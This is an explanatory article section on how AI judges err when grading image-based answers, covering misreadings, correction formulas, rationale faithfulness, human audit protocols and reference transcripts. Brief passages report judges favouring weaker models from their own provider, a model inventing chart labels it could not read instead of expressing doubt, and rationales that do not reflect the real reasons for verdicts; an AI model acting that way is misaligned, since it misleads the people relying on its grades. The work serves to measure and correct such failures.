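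A solution can contain several harmful errors but can lose agreement only once. If GPT-5.1's harmful errors fell on solutions at random, about 31% of solutions would have at least one (1 − e^−0.367). Some of those solutions had no agreement to lose, because GPT-5.1 disagreed with the expert on the points awarded for 25.5% of solutions even with correct transcripts. Excluding 25.5% of the 31% leaves an expected loss of about 23 percentage points, still nearly twice the observed 12.5.

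Misreadings that happen to make the grade match the expert's could offset part of the loss in agreement. But to close the whole gap, they would have to correct about 40% of the solutions that GPT-5.1 would otherwise have graded differently from the expert, which is implausible. More likely, harmful errors are concentrated in fewer solutions than chance predicts, or Sun and colleagues counted some errors as harmful in solutions where GPT-5.1 would have disagreed with the expert anyway.

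### False acceptances and false penalties

A test score can also hide errors because false acceptances raise it and false penalties lower it. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and b the share of correct answers that it fails. The judge passes p(1 − b) correct answers and (1 − p)a wrong ones, so the measured pass rate is

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

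If p = 0.70, a = 0.05 and b = 0.03 for a set of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 679 of the 700 correct answers and fails the other 21. It also passes 15 of the 300 wrong answers. The measured pass rate is therefore 69.4%, only 0.6 points below the true rate, although 36 verdicts (3.6%) are wrong. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel in the pass rate, where the error is (1 − p)a − pb, but the share of wrong verdicts is their sum, (1 − p)a + pb.

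This balance depends on how accurate the graded system is. With the same a and b, a system with 30% correct answers would score 32.6%, and one with 90% would score 87.8%. The misreadings raise the weaker system's score and lower the stronger one's, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 55.2.

The two rates also differ between judges. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember users, examined two judges' errors that affected whether an answer counted as correct. One judge was too strict in 64% of these errors, and the other was too lenient in 77%. Changing the judge could therefore change every score on a leaderboard even if the answers stayed the same.

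If a and b are known, solving the equation for p recovers the true rate:

p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, the corrected score is (0.694 − 0.05) / 0.92 = 0.70. The correction restores the average but doesn't change the judge's verdicts on the 21 correct answers it failed, so it can fix a benchmark score but not a student's mark.

### When a system shares the judge's misreadings

Suppose a second system also has p = 0.70 but tends to misread the same images in the same way as the judge. When both read 18.40 as 13.40, the judge passes the wrong answer. If this raises a to 0.20 and b stays at 0.03, the judge passes 60 of the 300 wrong answers instead of 15. The second system then scores 73.9%, 4.5 points above the first, although the two are equally accurate.

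Adding questions would only make the false lead look more certain. Shared misreadings could also reverse a real difference, since a system with the same tendency and only 66% correct answers would score 70.8% and still beat the first one. Keeping b fixed, if anything, understates the lead. A system that shares the judge's misreadings gives its correct answers mostly on images that the judge also reads correctly, so it should receive fewer false penalties.

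Whether a = 0.20 is realistic depends on how often errors coincide. If wrong answers come from misreadings and the judge passes only answers that match its own reading, then

a = P(judge misreads | system misreads) × P(same reading | both misread)

The value of *a* would be 0.20 if the judge misread a third of the images that the system misreads and their wrong readings matched in 60% of those cases. If the judge instead picked its wrong readings at random from the nine wrong digits, *a* would be about 0.04.

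The 60% comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

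Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each provider as a judge, treating its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Constant values of a and b produce much the same pattern, as the example with 30% and 90% shows, so this pattern alone doesn't establish that shared errors favour particular systems. Judges also overrated weaker models from their own provider more than other weak models, which is better evidence of such an effect.

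Those questions were all text. For images, the best reason to expect shared misreadings is repair, because arithmetic leads different models to the same wrong digit. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested ten models and predict that another model of this kind would make between 4.7 and 21.9 times as many repairs as its digit confusions imply. But repairs are uncommon, and the highest rate in their main test was 8% of false equations. A judge with that rate would share only 8% of the graded system's repairs if the two models repaired equations independently. Reaching 20% would require them to repair the same equations more often than chance, and Kawakatsu and Ishiyama don't report how often models repair the same equations.

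A panel of judges offers less protection than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all fail together.

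Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company did increase agreement between wrong answers, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. Checks that look for contradictions also miss shared errors that are internally consistent, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

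### Correcting scores with human labels

Researchers usually don't know a and b, but they can estimate them by having people label a sample of the answers. The inverted formula is then the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the human-labelled sample. The labellers must look at the images themselves, because if they work from the judge's transcript, they will treat its misreadings as correct.

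The denominator, 1 − a − b, is Youden's J. It measures how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, and any error in the estimated rates has a larger effect on the result as J shrinks. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because a judge that passes every answer is 90% accurate when 90% of the answers are correct, even though its J is zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that extra automated verdicts cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from a small human sample.

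Correcting the scores can widen the false lead. If a researcher measures a = 0.05 on the first system and uses it for both, the second system's score rises from 73.9% to 74.9%, and its lead grows from 4.5 to 4.9 points. With the second system's own rate of a = 0.20, its corrected score is (0.739 − 0.20) / 0.77 = 0.70, and the lead disappears.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure of this kind. He compared how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

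| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both systems | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Using separate rates avoided the false confidence, but with Mistral Large the 95% interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to be useful.

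PPI++ starts from the human-labelled accuracy of each system's sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on all the answers and on that sample:

estimate = human accuracy on sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on sample)

The weight λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels instead of dividing by a tiny J. PPI++ identified the better system here but estimated its lead at about three times the true size. In mathematics, where the systems were almost tied, its estimates were within about a point of the truth.

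Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval, which requires much of the labelling that shared rates were meant to save. Kim and colleagues also advise calibrating each pair of judge and graded model. Researchers sometimes have to assume that the rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a judge's counts of similar review comments using rates from samples that included AI reviews, and applied the same rates to pairs of human reviews. It calls this assumption plausible but untested.

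### Testing whether the misquotation caused the verdict

None of these corrections shows whether a misquotation caused a wrong verdict or only accompanied it. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives an example in which two rationales reach the same correct verdict, although one endorses a false calculation in the losing answer. Faint print could also make a judge misquote a receipt and reach an unreliable verdict that doesn't depend on the misquotation.

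Correcting the quotation and judging again can separate these cases. If the rationale contains "The receipt shows a total of 13.40", a researcher replaces 13.40 with 18.40, deletes everything after that sentence and has the judge continue to a new verdict. The researcher also repeats the procedure with the 13.40 left in place, because the verdict may change by chance. If C is the share of verdicts that change after correction and R the share that change on plain repetition, the effect of the misquotation is

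C − R

For example, if 40% of verdicts change after correction and 10% on repetition, the misquotation accounts for a change in about 30%.

In two-stage grading, the researcher can correct the transcript and rerun the grader. This is a cleaner test than correcting a one-stage judge, because the grader has no image to misread again. A one-stage judge may reread the receipt as 13.40 despite the correction, so an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the misreading was harmless.

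The difference C − R has the same form as Khanbayov and Kurban's verdict grounding score. However, they ran each condition only once, so they cannot separate the effect of re-encoding an image from ordinary variation.

That variation can be large even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same two answers to each of 50 text prompts ten times. Its verdicts changed at an average rate of 6.4%, but all the changes came from ten prompts, where the rate was 32.2%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same split between stable and unstable questions at a higher temperature. Each case therefore needs its own baseline from repeated runs. An average baseline would make misquotations look more harmful than they are if judges misquote mainly on difficult images, where their verdicts also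 vary most.

No study discussed here has run this test on misquoted text. The regrading step in the circuit homework study comes close. One model flagged likely misreadings in solutions that had lost points, and GPT-5.1 regraded those solutions with an instruction to disregard the flagged misreadings. Agreement with the expert on points rose from 69.9% to 74.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcripts and from 66.9% to 75.8% with GPT-5.1's. Part of the gain may come from the teaching assistant who graded the 3% to 4% of solutions with uncertain cases, or from the second attempt itself, since Sun and colleagues did not regrade without the flags.

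### Whether rationales reflect the reasons for verdicts

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, trained a small vision-language model to explain whether a photograph had been edited and then give a verdict. When they gave it the reasoning written for a different image, its verdict followed that reasoning every time.

Removing the region that the model cited as evidence of an edit changed 76.6% of its "edited" verdicts on edited photographs. Removing a random region of the same shape changed 36.9%, and only re-encoding the image changed 16.7%. The random removals show how much of the change can come from altering the image at all.

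This is an extreme case. In the training examples, reasoning that cited a region always led to the verdict "edited", so the model could learn to decide from its first sentence. The model was also barely better than chance at detecting edits. But the case shows how a false description early in a rationale can determine the verdict.

General-purpose judges also seem to use their rationales to some extent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without first writing an explanation. This shows that writing an explanation affects the verdict, but not that each quotation in the explanation affects it.

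Quotations chosen after a verdict can't have caused it. In the circuit homework study, GPT-5.1 assigned the deductions in one reply and selected the supporting quotations in the next. A misreading in the transcript could still have caused a deduction, but the quotation is only part of an explanation generated afterward.

A convincing rationale is also weak evidence that the verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators read judges' rationales for wrong verdicts and tried to identify the verdict each one supported. They identified the judge's verdict for 87% of the rationales and the correct one for only 2%.

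*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant information changes judges' explanations. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries with true, false or meaningless source labels. The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. The reported distances between explanations, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, are hard to believe, because by the paper's formula they would mean that the two explanations were closer to opposites than to paraphrases.

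Tapwal and colleagues tested a method in which the judge first records quotations as evidence, can't change them later, and scores only from them. When they replaced false labels with true ones, judges using this method changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% for judges that gave a verdict directly. The evidence in that study was text that the judge could copy. With an image, the judge might misquote the text and would be unable to correct it later, so someone would have to check the quotations before scoring begins.

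## Human spot-checks of verdicts and rationales

People can find misreadings by comparing a sample of a judge's output with the images. Such a spot-check can measure how often the verdicts are right, or how often the rationales quote the image correctly. A judge can do well on verdicts and still often misquote the image.

Suppose a receipt's total is 18.40 and the answer to grade is "14.80". A judge that misreads the total as 13.40 will fail the answer, which is the right verdict. A reviewer who checks only verdicts will count this as a success, but the same misreading would also have made the judge fail the correct answer, "18.40".

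### Right verdicts with faulty rationales

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small open model, Llama-3.2-11B, to judge answers about images by learning from its own evaluations. One version of the training kept an evaluation only if its verdict agreed with an answer key.

The image in Lin and colleagues' example shows a long number in purple, pixelated digits. Response A gives only a number. Response B gives a slightly different number and also describes the text's font, colour and position. The judge picked B, which they treat as correct, so the evaluation passed the filter. But in its rationale the judge praised the extra description and never mentioned that the two numbers differ. It described Response A, which by their account has one zero too many, as "simply stating the numbers visible in the image".

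The judge's instructions listed depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy. Its choice fits the preference for informative answers that Zou and colleagues found, and an answer with a wrong number and a longer description might have won for the same reason.

The preferred answer may be wrong too. In one machine-readable copy of the paper, the 13-digit number in the image has five zeros between the 7 and the 1, while Response A has six and Response B has four. The numbers are otherwise identical. However, the sentence explaining the mistake gives the same number as both the wrong reading and the correct one, so this copy must contain at least one error. Software may have dropped or added a zero when converting the page to text. It would be safer to count the digits in the original figure before using the example.

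Another example involves colour rather than counting zeros. Two answers describe a red double-decker bus, and one of them calls it blue. After the first round of training, the judge said that answer accurately identified the bus as blue, called both answers accurate, and preferred the other one because it was more detailed. After the third round, the judge gave the colour error in its rationale as the reason for its choice.

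Lin and colleagues also compared early and late rationales for 20 random examples without knowing which were which. They found the later reasoning better in 55% of cases and the earlier reasoning better in 10%. These preferences are a check of the rationales, but they don't measure how many false statements each one contains.

### Audits of verdicts

Most published audits check verdicts. One of the larger ones is in *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models notice a small change between two screenshots of a web page, such as bolder text or a different word. A program makes each change in the page's code and records it. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, compares a model's answer with that record and never sees the screenshots.

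Three volunteers each reviewed the same random sample of 477 verdicts. They saw both screenshots, the model's answer, the record of the change, and the judge's verdict with its reasoning. Individually, they agreed with 87.2%, 95.4% and 97.1% of the verdicts, and at least two of the three agreed with 97.1%.

All three reviewers found an error in only five cases (1.0%). Zhang and colleagues call this the strongest supported upper bound on the judge's error rate, but it is closer to a minimum, because it leaves out every error that even one reviewer missed or disputed. At least two reviewers found an error in 14 cases (2.9%), and the strictest reviewer found one in about 61 (12.8%). The published percentages imply that this reviewer alone objected to most of the verdicts on which the three disagreed.

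The judge in this audit worked from an exact text record, and about 3% of its verdicts were still wrong by majority opinion. Because the judge saw no images, the audit can't measure how often a judge misreads them. The models under test read the images. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, found 70.3% of the changes to the wording of a page.

*InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models write interactive science demonstrations, such as a block on a slope with a slider for the angle. A script operated each demonstration and took a screenshot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in this audit, read the screenshot itself, compared it with a reference screenshot using a checklist, and gave a score from 1 to 5.

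In a manual inspection of 200 of these decisions, fewer than 5% were misjudged. Chen and colleagues list five ways the judge failed. The first is numerical misreading, such as getting axis values or parameter labels wrong. The others are treating a difference in style as a scientific error, overlooking partly correct work in crowded screenshots, penalising a valid alternative layout, and misjudging an animation from a still picture.

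Chen and colleagues found errors in fewer than 5% of the 200 decisions they inspected, which means at most nine. These errors include five kinds of failure, so there can't be many of each, but the counts aren't reported. Chen and colleagues also don't report how they chose the decisions, how many people inspected them, or how far off a score had to be to count as misjudged. The audit confirms that a judge of this kind misreads numbers, but it doesn't measure how often.

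Human experts also scored 30 of the outputs independently. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.88, where 1 means that both ranked the outputs in the same order. It was 0.96 in chemistry but only 0.70 in earth science and 0.69 in computer science. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to dense displays with several panels. These figures are based on few outputs per subject, but they suggest where to look for errors.

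When the judge had the reference screenshot but no checklist, the correlation fell to 0.38, below the 0.74 it reached with neither. Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge with only a reference relies on overall resemblance. A screenshot with one wrong number on an axis still closely resembles the correct one.

### Agreement by type of error

An overall agreement rate can hide a type of error that the judge nearly always misses. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because its audit separates the types of error. Several models described charts from scientific papers, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, graded the descriptions using the chart, an expert's description and a checklist. Three annotators independently graded 120 of the same descriptions, which covered 30 charts, each described by four models.

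| Type of error | Flagged by people | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numerical value | 55 | 80 | 47 | 0.70 |
| Colour or other visual feature matched to the wrong item | 68 | 78 | 51 | 0.70 |
| Axis or legend misinterpreted | 17 | 20 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Content that is not in the chart | 30 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Purpose of the chart missing | 1 | 79 | 1 | 0.03 |

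F1 combines the share of human flags that the judge also raised with the share of the judge's flags that people also raised. For numerical values, these shares are 47/55 (85%) and 47/80 (59%). The judge found most of the descriptions in which people saw a wrong number, but it also reported wrong numbers in 33 others. Some of those may be false penalties because the judge misread the chart. Others may be errors that the annotators missed, which the audit can't reveal because it treats their marks as correct.

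Even in the 47 matches, people and the judge may have been referring to different numbers, because a match only means that they reported the same type of error in the same description.

The judge's results are most worrying for invented content. People found it in 30 descriptions, and the judge agreed on only two. Oamen and colleagues conclude that the judge treats plausible inventions as valid. But it may have recorded some of them as another type of error, since it found some kind of accuracy error in 118 of the 120 descriptions. The judge also caught every description in which people found an accuracy error, but this means little because it flagged nearly all the descriptions.

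The judge's scores also averaged 15 points lower than the human ones on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.4 points for Gemma 3 27B and 25.6 for GPT-5.2, the best of the four models at this task, so the judge understated the differences between good and bad systems. Oamen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80, which with four models and no ties means that two adjacent models swapped places, although they write that the gaps don't change the ranking.

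### Asking reviewers what they think of an explanation

Reviewers can also rate explanations, which is quicker than checking them. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, a study of undergraduate exams from Bangladesh. The explanations were attention maps, which highlight the parts of a page that a model supposedly used for a mark, so the results are only indirect evidence about written rationales.

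Four members of the teaching staff rated the same ten marks and their explanations from 1 to 5 on five statements, such as whether the explanation was clear and whether they trusted the mark. One reviewer's trust ratings averaged 1.4 and another's averaged 4.2. Agreement among the four was about −0.03 on a measure where identical ratings would score 1, so the ratings depended more on the reviewer than on the explanation.

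Tonmoy and colleagues also tested whether the maps were accurate. They covered the highlighted areas, had the model grade the page again, and compared the change in the mark with that from covering random areas of the same total size. With 10% of the page covered, the mark changed by an average of 0.37 for highlighted areas and 0.28 for random ones. With 50% covered, it changed more for random areas (0.82) than for highlighted ones (0.62). None of the differences was statistically significant. With only 30 marks, the test could have missed a modest advantage for the maps, but it gave reviewers no good reason to trust them.

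Regrading the work is more demanding, and human graders often disagree with each other. Two other teachers regraded 291 rubric items without seeing the examiner's marks or the model's. They gave exactly the same mark on 19.6% of the items. Markers could use steps of 0.05, which made exact matches less likely, and the two were within one mark of each other on 85.6% of the items. Still, the average difference was 0.69 marks, which is substantial because most items were worth four marks or less. If a reviewer and a judge differ by half a mark, the judge may have misread a line, or the two may value the same line differently.

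Questions about what the text says have clearer answers than questions about how to score it. For example, teachers can usually agree on whether a student wrote a minus sign, though they may disagree about how many points to deduct if it is missing.

### A protocol for checking rationales

Reviewers spot-checking for misread text should therefore determine what text the image contains before they evaluate the judge. The following procedure combines the useful parts of these audits.

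1. The reviewer sees the image and the question or rubric, but not the rationale or the verdict, and writes down the text needed to mark the answer. If the answer is separate from the image, it stays hidden too. Anything illegible is recorded as illegible.
2. The reviewer then sees the answer and the rationale, and marks each quotation as correct, wrong or impossible to check.
3. For each wrong quotation, the reviewer decides whether the difference matters to the question or rubric.
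4. The reviewer decides what the verdict should have been, and only then sees the judge's verdict.
5. A second reviewer repeats the procedure for part of the sample, and the two settle any differences by looking at the image again.

Many rationales include the verdict, so the fourth step may require covering part of the text. The third and fourth steps need separate entries because their combinations mean different things. In this table, the question asks for the receipt's total, which is 18.40.

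| Answer | Judge's quotation and verdict | Quotation | Matters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.40 | Total 13.40, fail | Wrong | Yes | Wrong |
| 14.80 | Total 13.40, fail | Wrong | Yes | Right |
| 14.80 | Total 18.40, pass | Correct | – | Wrong |
| 18.40 | Total 18.40, bread 4.70 instead of 4.10, pass | Wrong | No | Right |

A reviewer who checks only verdicts will find the cases in the first and third rows but can't tell them apart, although they need different remedies. Cases in the second row are a sign of possible errors in grading future answers.

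Some rationales quote nothing. In the digit example, the judge accepted Response A's number as what the image shows without repeating either number. Reviewers should check text endorsed this way as if the judge had quoted it.

Human checkers also need the judge's original output, not a new explanation written on request, because a rationale from a second run may explain a different mark. When Tonmoy and colleagues ran each of their three main trained models five times with some randomness, between 50% and 64% of the marks changed at least once.

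### Choosing which verdicts to review

A random sample may contain few misreadings because they are rare. Reviewers will find more by favouring images with dense text and scores close to a boundary, where a small misreading can change the outcome. Items worth many marks also deserve attention, because in the exam study the best single model's average error was 0.27 marks on items worth up to two marks and 0.60 on items worth more than three.

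A judge's own expressions of doubt are a poor guide to which rationales need checking. Oamen and colleagues blurred chart labels until they were unreadable, then asked models about them. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases. In one, it answered "Customer Support", a category that did not appear in the chart, when the blurred label was "Academic Funding". Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases and gave no warning in the rest.

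A sample that favours difficult cases overstates the overall error rate unless each group is weighted by its real size. Suppose a judge has produced 10,000 verdicts, of which 2,000 involve dense text or borderline scores. Reviewers check 150 of these and find 12 errors, or 8%. They check 50 of the other 8,000 and find one error, or 2%. Simply adding the two groups gives 13 errors in 200, or 6.5%. The weighted rate is

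0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.2%

This estimate depends heavily on the 50 ordinary verdicts, since one more error among them would raise it by 1.6 points, to 4.8%. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 for a random sample of 200 with the same true rate. The reviewers found about twice as many errors as a random sample would contain, but their estimate of the overall rate is less precise.

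The best split of 200 reviews for estimating the overall rate would be about 65 difficult cases and 135 ordinary ones. Reviewers who mainly want examples of misreading should include a larger share of difficult cases. Those who want to correct a benchmark's scores with the methods described earlier need enough ordinary ones.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose reviewers find ten errors in a random sample of 200. The observed rate is 5%, but another sample would have given a different number. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p̂ in a sample of n, its ends are

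(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.05 and n = 200, the interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. The result is compatible with a judge that makes one error in 37 verdicts and with one that makes an error in 11.

If reviewers check 200 verdicts and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance that all 200 would be correct is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among 10,000 verdicts, a 1.5% error rate would mean about 150 errors. The upper bound after n reviews with no errors is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.5% takes 600 reviews.

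The published audits look less precise once intervals are calculated. In *DiffSpot*, the 14 errors in 477 that a majority of reviewers found give an interval of 1.8% to 4.9%. Even the five errors that all three reviewers found are compatible with a rate of up to 2.4%, well above the supposed bound of 1.0%. Assuming a random sample, nine errors in 200, the most that *InteractScience* could have had, would give 2.4% to 8.3%. The true rate could be above 5% even though the observed rate was below it.

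Error rates for smaller groups are even less certain. If only 40 of the 200 verdicts involve dense text and two of those are wrong, the interval for dense text is 1.4% to 16.5%. A general spot-check of this size can show that a judge sometimes misreads crowded pages, but it is too small to establish whether the judge misreads them more often than simple ones.

All these intervals assume that the verdicts are independent. They are not if several come from the same page, because one blurred photograph can spoil all of them. The formula given earlier for the number of independent votes in a panel works here too. With four verdicts from each of 50 pages and a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same page, 200 reviews are worth only about

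200 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 105

independent ones. Taking one verdict per page avoids the loss.

### Reviewers' own mistakes

Human reviewers also misread images, as both readers did in the equation experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a program to create the changes in *DiffSpot* partly because people comparing pictures tend to miss subtle differences. They cite psychological research on this going back to 1997. The volunteers who checked the verdicts could also miss differences, although they knew what to look for from the record of each change.

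A fluent rationale may add to the problem by leading the reviewer to repeat the grader's misreading. Someone who has just read that "the receipt shows a total of 13.40" may see a faint 8 as a 3. The evidence for this is indirect. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* found that rationales made wrong verdicts look well supported, but that doesn't show that people who can see the image would believe such a rationale.

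The *DiffSpot* reviewers, who saw the judge's reasoning first, agreed with 87% to 97% of its verdicts. As expected, the people who marked chart descriptions and exam answers independently disagreed much more, with the judge in one audit and with each other in the other. But they had to choose a score on a long scale, whereas the *DiffSpot* reviewers only had to say whether a verdict was right, so the difference in agreement can't be attributed to seeing the rationales.

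Planted errors could directly test whether reading the rationale first makes reviewers miss more misreadings. Before the review, someone changes a digit in the quotations of 80 correct rationales. Reviewers are randomly assigned to transcribe the image first or to read the rationale first, and each group checks 40 of the rationales. If the first group finds 36 planted errors and the second finds 28, reading the rationale first has lowered detection from 90% to 70%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as 13.40 for 18.40. A change to 99.99 would be too easy to spot.

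The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also helps to interpret the rest of the review. If they catch only 70% of misquotations, finding none in 200 real rationales puts the upper bound on the misquotation rate at 2.1% instead of 1.5%. Errors are harder to catch when reviewers share the judge's expectations. Someone who reads "Primany" as "Primary" will approve a rationale that makes the same mistake, so some planted errors should be corrections of misspellings or wrong sums in the image. If reviewers miss many of these, two people should transcribe the text independently, which is also the first step in building a reference transcript.

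## Checking quotations against reference transcripts and independent text recognition

Once two independent transcribers agree on a reference transcript of the text in an image, a program can check every quotation in every rationale about that image, while human reviewers have time to check only a small sample.

### What the transcript has to record

A reference transcript keeps spelling, digits and signs exactly as they appear, including mistakes. If a table contains the label "Primany", or a student wrote 3 + 2 = 6, the transcript contains the same mistake. If the transcriber corrects it, a judge that makes the same correction will wrongly pass the check.

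Transcribers should mark illegible text instead of guessing. If they write "1[8 or 3].40" when a digit is unclear, a program can send any verdict that depends on that digit to a person. They should also use a separate mark for crossed-out text, because graders usually ignore deletions, and describe drawings, including their labels.

Sun and colleagues show one of the drafts that experts corrected for the circuit homework. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a parallel circuit as a series circuit, read "t ≥ 0" as "+ 20", and dropped a minus sign from two lines. The experts fixed all of these errors.

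Correcting a model's draft transcript is faster than transcribing from scratch, but an expert may overlook a student's mistake that the model has corrected, because the corrected line looks right. The prompt for the drafts made this more likely because it included the original problem to help the model read the handwriting and did not tell it to keep the student's mistakes. Sun and colleagues gave the two Qwen models they tested a stricter prompt, which included an instruction not to write F = ma if the student had written F = m.

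One transcript of a benchmark image can be reused for every system's answers about it. In an exam, each page is new and has only one answer to grade, so transcribing every page by hand would probably take longer than marking the exam. Teachers could still transcribe a sample of the pages.

### Giving the judge the reference

A judge that receives a reference doesn't need to read the image. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) used short reference answers this way in *FREAK*. They edited realistic pictures so that one detail contradicts common sense, for example by moving the red lamp of a traffic light to the bottom, and asked models about that detail. In some pictures, the altered detail is text.

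A judge that relied on its own expectations could easily accept the wrong answers to such questions. For the 799 open questions, Yin and colleagues therefore gave the judge, GPT-5-mini, both the right answer and the typical wrong one. The prompt included the rule "You must not use your own observation of the image". The judge classified each answer as correct, the typical error or some other error.

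But the judge still received the image, with instructions to take only a rough understanding from it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5-mini misreads some of the pictures. They compared its verdicts with a person's on 100 to 114 answers from each of 13 models. The two chose the same category 91.08% of the time on average, and agreed on whether the answer was correct 94.96% of the time. They tested the judge only with both the image and the instruction, so the comparison can't show whether the instruction works. Leaving the image out would more reliably stop the judge from using it.

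Disagreement also varied around the average from one graded model to another. The judge and the person disagreed about correctness on 13 of 106 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on only 1 of 114 from GLM-4.5V. Error rates that vary this much between systems can distort a ranking, even when the judge has the right answers.

### Incomplete and wrong references

A judge may also apply a reference too strictly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o decided whether descriptions of 30 British traffic signs meant the same as references that two of the researchers had written. One researcher checked 49 of its verdicts and accepted 17 descriptions that GPT-4o had rejected, but rejected none that it had accepted. The sample deliberately included disputed cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower.

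In one such dispute, the reference answer is that drivers must slow down enough to be able to stop immediately, while the graded answer is that they should reduce speed and proceed with caution. The reference is the researchers' paraphrase of the sign's meaning, not the legal text, so it can't establish whether the missing detail matters. A word-for-word transcript avoids arguments about paraphrase, but someone still has to decide how much of it an answer must mention. Yin and colleagues mark the part of a reference answer that is enough on its own.

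Noe and colleagues also covered up to 90% of each sign but kept the reference for the whole sign. A model that guesses the hidden part correctly gets the same credit as if it had read it. A test of reading needs a reference that matches the image the model received, with the hidden parts marked as illegible.

A mistake in a reference does more damage than an occasional misreading by the judge. If the reference misstates a receipt's total as 13.40, the judge will reject the correct answer from every system that gives it, and repeating the run won't reveal the problem. Questions that nearly all strong systems get "wrong" are a good place to look for such mistakes.

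### When the image still helps

Even a perfect transcript leaves out some of what an image shows. In *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation*, Kimura and Suzuki (2026) measured how much this matters when a model judges translated comics. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, always received the transcribed Japanese text and an English translation, and in some conditions it also received the Japanese page.

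They planted 75 translation errors meant to be hard to recognise without the picture. In one scene, a doctor looks at a patient's beard. The Japanese line mentions a beard but not whose it is, and the altered translation has "MY BEARD" instead of "HIS BEARD".

| Given to the judge along with the two texts | Planted errors found | Errors reported per translation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.9% | 1.11 |
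| Blank image, with instructions to use it | 52.0% | 1.03 |
| Page image | 81.6% | 1.40 |
| Page image, with instructions to use it | 80.5% | 1.20 |

Giving the judge the page raised the detection rate by 23.7 points. Part of this increase may come from the judge reporting more errors of every kind, which makes it more likely to report the planted one. The drop with a blank image could be chance, because it amounts to only four or five errors and the judge ran once in each condition.

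Kimura and Suzuki selected these errors because they depend on the picture, so the gain is weak evidence about ordinary translations. They also ran the judge on the official English version and asked six people to compare its reports with and without the image on 40 pages where the two reports differed. They preferred the report made with the image in 73 responses and the one made without it in 87, and called 80 a tie. In 22.9% of responses they noted a benefit from the image, such as a valid error that the text alone did not reveal. In 10.8% they noted harm, such as a misread picture or an overlooked problem in the text.

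Developers can leave out the image when a person could grade the answer from the transcript alone, as with a receipt's total. The judge also needs the image for questions such as who is speaking or which resistor an arrow points to. It can still misread the image in those cases, so its quotations need checking too.

### Testing the quotations in a rationale

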